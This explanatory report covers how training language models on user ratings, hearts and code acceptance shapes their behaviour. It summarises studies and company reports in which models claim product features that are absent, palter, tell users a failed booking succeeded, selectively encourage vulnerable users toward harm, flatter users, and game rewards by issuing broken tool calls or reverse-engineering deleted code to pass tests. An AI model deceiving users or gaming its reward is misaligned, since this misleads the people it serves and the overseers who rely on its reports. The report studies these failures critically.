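Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, read the chatbot's pre-generated replies, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

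| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

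The participants spent imaginary money on requirements the researchers had assigned, which probably made a bad purchase less upsetting than a real one. The study also did not include a chatbot from before the training, so it shows that the two kinds of feedback produce different chatbots, but the evidence that immediate feedback made a chatbot worse than it had been comes from the simulations.

The simulations are only informative to the extent that the 70B model's judgments match people's. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority in only 80% of scenarios would still have about a one-in-nine chance of matching it in all ten.

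### False claims and internal estimates

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, looked more closely at what the chatbots trained on immediate feedback told customers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios and prepared three versions of the chatbot's table. In one the product had the feature the customer wanted, in one it lacked the feature, and in one the feature was not specified. Another language model recorded what each reply claimed. The table below gives the share of replies from Llama-3-8B that claimed the product had the feature.

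| Chatbot's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way, reaching 79% for unspecified features and 71% for absent ones. The training made Llama-3-8B slightly better at confirming features that were present, but mostly it made the model claim that features were present even when they were absent or unspecified. Across the three equally common conditions, the share of Llama-3-8B's positive claims that the table supported fell from 73% to 39%.

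Training might lead a chatbot to make more false claims by making its internal estimates less accurate, or by making it less likely to report the facts accurately. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether the product had the feature, allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers, and treated the probability of "yes" as its internal estimate. After training, the model claimed the feature far more often, especially when this estimate was low. The researchers conclude that false claims increased more because the model stopped reporting the truth than because its internal estimates became less accurate.

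They summarise the link between estimates and claims in a number they call the Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - \left| r(p, y) \right|$$

Here $p$ is the internal estimate, $y$ is 1 if the chatbot claims the feature and 0 if it does not, and $r$ is the correlation between them. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the estimates, though a consistent liar would also score near 0, with a negative correlation. An index near 1 means that the claims and estimates are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

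The index alone cannot show that the estimates stayed accurate, because it would also rise if training had made them noisier. The comparison of claims at the same level of estimate is better evidence, but it assumes that the model's answer to one question reflects its real opinion when it answers another. A forced yes or no is also a poor fit for an unspecified feature, and the researchers acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. Ignorance is still unlikely to explain the claims about absent features, since the table in the chatbot's prompt listed those features as absent.

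The chatbots also learned to mislead without stating anything false, which the researchers call paltering. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the table showed that two of the three models had one. The trained chatbot recommended the third as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its bagless design. In a statistical model of customers' purchases, the loss of utility associated with paltering grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after.

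This result is less certain than the count of false claims. A judge can check whether a chatbot claimed a feature by comparing the reply with the table, but labelling a reply as paltering requires deciding what is misleading. When 1,200 people labelled replies for paltering and three similar faults, they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, though the AI judge matched the majority in 70–90% of cases.

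Both papers used the same small models and the same artificial shop, so the later one is not an independent replication. The shop is also unusually favorable to dishonesty, because the chatbot is the customer's only source of information, a sale often depends on a single hidden feature, and no customer comes back. On two test sets outside the shop, one on politics and one with 100 other assistant roles, use of the misleading styles rose by only about 4–10%.

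El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a much weaker effect in a different sales task. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write pitches for Amazon products, using the choices of simulated customers. With one training method, the Llama model's pitches beat those of the untrained model in 56% of simulated comparisons, and real people also preferred them in 56% of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In a social media task, the other model, Qwen, produced almost three times as much disinformation after training, while Llama produced less. Misrepresentation may have risen so little in the sales task because a model could win with better prose when both pitches described the same product, while a truthful chatbot in the shop often had to disappoint the customer.

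### When few users can be misled

Most users might mark down a chatbot that misled them, and their ratings might outweigh those of the gullible few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a few months before the shop experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in repeated rounds of conversation and retraining.

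In one of the four settings, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot instead said that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened. Any user could be misled this way because the error was hidden.

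The test with few vulnerable users used a therapy-like setting in which simulated users described temptations such as drug use. Most users approved of responsible advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

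The reweighting formula for RLHF explains why the majority's ratings did not protect against this. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the best reply to one user depends only on how that kind of user rates replies. The majority's ratings would restrain the model only if it could not tell the two groups apart. A rare group provides fewer examples to learn from, but 2% was enough in this experiment.

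Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have believed the problem was solved.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Of the several versions tested, none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter detected less reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

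Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. They showed no change when only 2% of users were vulnerable, presumably because the test questions rarely resembled those users' messages. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers had instructed the simulated users how to react, and they call one of the four settings unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model learns if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

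### Reactions from real users

Meta has since run an experiment with a larger model and real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model partly on "love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to replies. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on data from annotators. Then they randomly assigned users to one of three versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts for each version.

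| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users attach hearts to only about one reply in 1,000, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The replies became more cheerful, and their length hardly changed. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The high-weight version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not tried to leave.

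The timing of the reactions caused the goodbyes. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to end conversations early. A heart given for a whole conversation counted as praise for its last message, which is a different timing problem from the one in the simulated shop, where customers rated too early to know the outcome.

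Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so training a chatbot on it alone would have done little to reward accuracy. However, the experiment did not compare the accuracy of the three versions' answers. Helpfulness may have fallen because giving weight to hearts leaves less of the training effort for everything else, so the fall does not prove that users like unhelpful replies.

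*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing chatbots for a live product, describes similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often did not rate a clarifying question but did rate the concrete answer that followed, so a reward model trained on their ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. The reward model also relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these signals as a direct training reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

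In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They were looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or dictating messages to a partner. Users gave the conversations the classifier flagged a thumbs up more often than average.

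The researchers also looked at the rarer conversations in which the harm had apparently already happened. Ratings were far below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not reflect their own values, such as by sending a message it had written, but above average where users had adopted a false belief. Most of the people with false beliefs showed no sign of regret, so time had not made them better judges of the conversation. The low ratings for regretted actions are less informative than they look, because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

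### Whether annotators create the same incentive

Annotators have the same weakness as the customers in the shop, since they usually grade an answer before anyone has used it. But some of the problems in these experiments depend on features of user feedback that paid annotation usually lacks. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will grade it, so it cannot single out a gullible 2%. It can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average, unless the annotators hold the conversations themselves and their messages reveal something about them.

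Annotators also have less reason than a customer to hope that the cheap television has 8K resolution, so they may be less receptive to false good news. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture about sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues offer some support for this from Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to choose the best. The reward model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting by its scores barely changed how common the harmful replies were. Real users had rated conversations of this kind more highly, so the reward model appears less biased towards them than raw user feedback, though it did not discourage them. The comparison is rough, because the prompts were artificial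 and the users had rated whole conversations rather than competing replies.

A developer can give hindsight to annotators more easily than to users, by showing annotators a simulated or actual outcome before they grade. For code, this can just mean running the program on some inputs, though annotators will see only the faults those inputs trigger.

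## Reports from products trained on user reactions

Users of a popular product react to millions of answers a day for free, whereas annotators must be paid to wait for an outcome before grading. Several companies have trained on such reactions and described the results. Their reports cover real users and real work, which the simulated shop lacked, but each company chose what to publish and mostly kept the underlying data private.

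### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April, usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

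OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy in combination with the others. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

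An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward for correcting a user's mistake is 1 point higher than the reward for agreeing with it, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The correction is still 0.6 ahead after any one change, but the agreeing answer is 0.2 ahead after all three. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, then at an optimisation pressure of $\beta = 5$ the correction's share is 95% after any one change and 27% after all three.

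OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. It called the signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. It documented sycophancy in the update but did not report that ChatGPT's code got worse.

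### Why the tests before release missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, none of which tracked sycophancy as a condition of release. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Despite their unease, OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

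OpenAI trained a model partly on thumbs ratings, then tested it with A/B tests that measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. If users reward agreement, the same bias raises both the training reward and the test result, so the test cannot expose it. In a similar check at Meta, Han and colleagues found that their reward model's scores for ten versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received from real users. They recommend using the scores to decide on releases, but only alongside separate checks of factuality and helpfulness, because the scores mainly reflect a positive tone.

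OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It then changed its release process so that problems such as deception or unreliability can block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In August, it reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly.

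User retention is measured later than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it isn't necessarily a more reliable signal. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company which chooses releases by A/B test will implicitly optimise for retention, even if retention isn't part of any training reward. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of single answers. The pressure is weak if the company compares only a few candidates, and people also return to products that help them. Meta chose hearts as a reward partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. People who already like a chatbot would both give hearts and return, so this correlation doesn't show that replies which earn hearts cause users to stay.

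### Sycophancy in later chatbots

Users also preferred a later model that scored as more sycophantic. In November 2025, xAI sent a growing share of live traffic to early versions of Grok 4.1 for two weeks. Users chose the new model over its predecessor in 64.78% of comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which a user asks a question and supplies misleading information. The earlier model scored 0.07 and the two versions of Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 and 0.23, where lower is better, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*.

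Users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for other reasons, such as better writing. The case is also poor evidence that user reactions cause sycophancy, because xAI used AI models as judges to reward style, personality and helpfulness. But it does show that a model can do well in a live comparison and still be sycophantic.

Anthropic has described a way to reduce sycophancy that did not rely on user ratings. In a 2026 report, it found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to give in and used them to create artificial training examples. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and sycophancy also fell in other kinds of guidance.

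Rated conversations are also an unusual sample. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study of rated Claude conversations that people tend to rate exchanges that stand out, so the data probably contain too many very good and very bad ones. The mix may also change as models improve. The share of rated conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that users had fewer basic failures to complain about. If so, improvements in models make thumbs ratings less informative about competence and relatively more informative about what people enjoy hearing.

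### Code suggestions that programmers accept

Coding tools can record what users do instead of what they say they like. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the share of suggestions that programmers accept. In *The road to better completions* (October 2025), GitHub explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. A suggestion that a programmer accepts and then deletes a minute later counts as a success on the original measure but not on this one.

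Cursor, a rival coding tool, uses acceptance directly as a training reward for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

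$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore seems to have hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Most of the gain came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This helps programmers concentrate, but the higher acceptance rate does not mean that the accepted code was better. A suggestion with a hidden bug earns the full 0.75 reward if the programmer accepts it.

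### Cursor's five-hour training loop

In March 2026 Cursor described a more ambitious version of this method for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work, so they train on real users.

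In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if no result is significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day. This speed keeps the training *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from its own recent outputs instead of those of an older version. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

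In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came faster. Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error, and does not say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, a persistence rate of 80% would have risen to about 82%. The improvements are small, and the measures are close to the reward. CursorBench is a more independent check, but Cursor used it here only to rule out a significant decline.

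Jackson and colleagues also report two ways Composer exploited the reward. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

The arithmetic is similar to Tab's. Suppose success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1, and a broken call gets 0 because it is discarded. Attempting a task with probability $p$ of success gets $2p - 1$ on average, so a broken call does better whenever $p$ is below one half. The zero for doing nothing was deliberate in Tab but an accident of data cleaning in Composer. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they also get −1, attempting the task is never worse than making a broken call.

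The other, subtler fault was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise that share, though it does not explain how.

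Meta's training on heart reactions halved the number of follow-up questions, whereas Composer's reward encouraged questions because they contain no code to penalise. This contrast suggests that neither result measures how much users like questions in general.

Both of Composer's faults came from a mismatch between users' reactions and the trained reward, not from reviewers approving work that only looked correct. Broken calls became more common because Cursor discarded the evidence that they failed, and questions became more common because the reward function did not penalize them suitably. Cursor could therefore correct the mismatch without asking users to check more carefully. Both faults are still relevant to the claim about effort, because the agent learned to avoid difficult work.

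### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward can contain an error. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

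Cursor's own examples give this argument little support. Cursor discovered the clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, not through user complaints. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but that annoyance could not affect the reward while Cursor was discarding the training examples that contained them.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. For a later model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered it to recover the form of a deleted function. In another it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

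Even so, real tasks remove one kind of cheating, because they usually have no planted answer to find. Recovering a function from a cache counts as a workaround only because Cursor had deleted the function to set an exercise. A programmer who had really lost the code would be glad to get it back. On a real task, passing the tests is also only a means to something the user wants.

The GPT-4o update also offers some support for Cursor's view. Within three days of the first release, OpenAI had learned from usage and user feedback of a fault that its offline tests had missed. But anyone who read the replies critically could see this fault in ordinary conversation, whereas a bug that makes code fail on one input in ten thousand is not visible in that way.

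Developers can also notice a fault before they find its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The habit came from a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, not from user feedback. The reward accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the same habit at once.

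Jackson and colleagues' most careful claim is that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether the reward does capture what users want. Users want code that will still work next month, but according to the same post, their feedback usually arrives within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit.

### What each signal can register

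The reactions that companies collect differ in when they arrive and in which faults can affect them.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can register | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb or heart | Usually soon after the reply | Pleasure or annoyance at an answer | False claims that the user believes; views of people who never rate |
| Accepted suggestion | When the programmer sees it | Whether the code looks like what the programmer wanted | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
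| Code that persists | After an interval the company chooses | Whether anyone undid or rewrote the code | Faults that nobody has met yet |
| Complaint or pasted error | When the user meets a problem | Crashes and other visible failures | Wrong results that cause no error; users who leave without complaining |

Acceptance also varies with the user's experience. Cursor describes a study of tens of thousands of its users in which junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. The rate of accepting agents' code was about 6% higher for each standard deviation of additional experience. Senior developers may give clearer instructions and so receive better code, or they may have a different threshold for accepting it, and the acceptance rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

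Whether code stays in the codebase is a stronger signal, because the user has had time to change it. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, define Cursor's "Keep Rate" as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting in a stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign of failure.

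Neither Cursor post compares kept edits with an independent test of correctness. Users may keep faulty code because they haven't encountered its bugs or because the project is a throwaway, and they may remove correct code because their plans changed. A user who failed to notice a bug would also move on to the next feature.

Another set of invented figures shows why a rise in persistence is weak evidence that more edits are correct. Suppose that of every 100 edits, 80 are correct, 15 are subtly wrong and 5 are obviously wrong, and that users keep 90%, 85% and 20% respectively. The overall rate is 85.75%, and a relative rise of 2.28% adds about two percentage points. Training could produce that rise by turning 2.8 obviously wrong edits into correct ones or 3.0 into subtly wrong ones, and Cursor's published result fits either change about equally well.

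In team projects, maintainers also review proposed code changes, called pull requests, before merging them. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis of 567 pull requests that Anthropic's Claude Code generated, of which maintainers merged 83.8%. According to the paper, whether such acceptance leads to lasting quality "remains an open empirical question".

Cursor's developers have also discussed slower signals. ZenML's summary of one of their conversations lists whether users switch to a different model and whether they stop using the product. The developers were interested in reward models that use data on what a user did after receiving a suggestion, which they thought would allow much longer training before reward hacking set in. Like the hindsight ratings in the simulated shop, the scores from such a reward model would depend partly on an edit's consequences.

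However, waiting for consequences conflicts with updating the model quickly. A model that Cursor updates every five hours can learn only from reactions that arrive within those hours. If a bug surfaces a week later, Cursor may have replaced the model more than 30 times, and the complaint would be about an old version's output. Training on that complaint would bring back the older data that the short cycle was meant to avoid. Cursor could still add the failure to its tests, which do not depend on which version wrote the code.

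Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also "crisper", because a user who returns after several hours will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. The user will also have more code to check, so the value of this feedback will depend on how much of that code they examine.

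## Whether approval favours shorter or longer work

The claim about effort is that reviewers who see only a result reward the shorter way of reaching it. "Shorter" can mean a shorter answer, fewer steps and checks, or less time and computation. These don't always go together, since an agent can run forty tests and reply in one sentence.

### Length of the answer

Early evidence suggested that approval favours longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, and answers grew longer on all three. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, the average length rose from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, and 27% and 53% on the other two datasets.

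They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. These answers averaged 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a higher average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, so training on length had changed something else that the judges liked.

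Human preference for longer responses can be slight. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Training can enlarge a slight preference for length, just as it can enlarge one for agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF made a small bias towards length much larger.

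Larger differences in length affect votes more clearly. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on users' choices between two responses shown side by side in the company's chat app. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with the remaining votes being losses or ties.

Leaderboards now try to remove this effect. In the method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, length gets its own term in the Bradley–Terry formula:

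$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and $\gamma$ is the weight that best fits the votes. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of 2024 and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A follow-up by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, estimated a weight of 0.238 for length and at most 0.029 for any formatting feature.

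These weights do not prove that people like length for its own sake. Explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it longer and may also make it better, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether people preferred the length or the explanation. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred responses to clinical cases were longer even when they were no better on the qualities that mattered for safety.

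AI judges may favour longer answers more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts an AI judge's verdicts to estimate what they would be if both answers were equally long. The adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's human-voted ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, although Arena voters also favour longer answers.

The main evidence that approval favours shorter work comes from newer reward models that overcorrected for length. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones of similar length, about 170 words. They then had a language model pad the correct answer to about 480 words and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct answer.

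| Reward model | Correct answer unpadded | Correct answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The four newer reward models gave padded answers lower scores, sometimes so much lower that a wrong answer scored higher, but training with such a model can still lengthen a chatbot's replies. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Llama-8B to train Qwen3-8B on chat prompts. Qwen3-8B's average reply on the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. Perhaps the reward model gives lower scores for padding in a finished solution but higher scores for a chat reply that covers more points. The added length wasn't needed for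 the higher benchmark score, because a version trained with a length penalty scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens.

So approval usually favours longer answers, which contradicts the claim about effort in its simplest form.

### Penalties on steps

A reward model that reads only the final answer has no direct way to tell whether an agent opened the relevant file. Developers can make those steps count by charging for them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the penalty it used in training its coding agent:

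$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The input $x$ is a weighted sum of token counts (for the agent's thinking, tool calls, tool output and final message) and the number of tool calls and turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Because tool output counts, opening a long file raises $x$ more than opening a short one, and running a test suite adds to several terms at once.

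The penalty rises with $x$, but more and more slowly. With the invented values $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, it is $2(\sqrt{1+x} - 1)$. The first three units of work then add 2 to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only about 0.3. Cursor wanted the agent to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones, and reasoned that users feel each extra step more on a small task. Composer 2 also learned to make several tool calls in parallel, which reduces the number of turns without skipping any work. To discourage unfinished work, Cursor also penalised the agent for writing to-do items and then abandoning them.

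*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, uses a different rule. A completed run that solves the task earns the full reward of 1 if the agent generates no more than $N$ tokens, and $1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$ if it generates a larger number $n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, generating $2N$ tokens lowers the reward by about 0.07. A failed run earns 0 whatever its length, so an agent has little reason to save tokens at the risk of failing. Text returned by tools doesn't count towards $n$, so reading a file reduces the reward less than under Cursor's rule. But the agent gains nothing by checking for faults that the test of success can't detect, and the tokens it generates to do so can lower its reward.

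*Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) trains coding agents to avoid unproductive turns while still solving as many tasks.

### What penalties do to accuracy

A length penalty can badly damage a model if nothing counteracts it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. In some runs they added a much weaker term that depended on the length of wrong answers. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

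| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, stable run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Same bonus, run that collapsed | 59.6% | 591 |
| Same bonus, plus a term for wrong answers with weight 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |

The learning algorithm contributed to these collapses. It generates 16 answers to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If there were only two answers, both correct, a trivial difference in length might give them rewards of 1.29 and 1.28. The algorithm would turn those rewards into +1 and −1, the same values as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

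Lee and colleagues mostly blame the term for wrong answers, because all three weights they tried for it led to collapse. Their evidence is thin, since one of the two runs without the term also collapsed. The formula they give for these runs also subtracts more reward for short wrong answers than for long ones, the reverse of what their explanation assumes. Their remedy, reducing the bonus whenever accuracy dropped, is more convincing, because the model then used 62% fewer tokens and stayed about as accurate as before.

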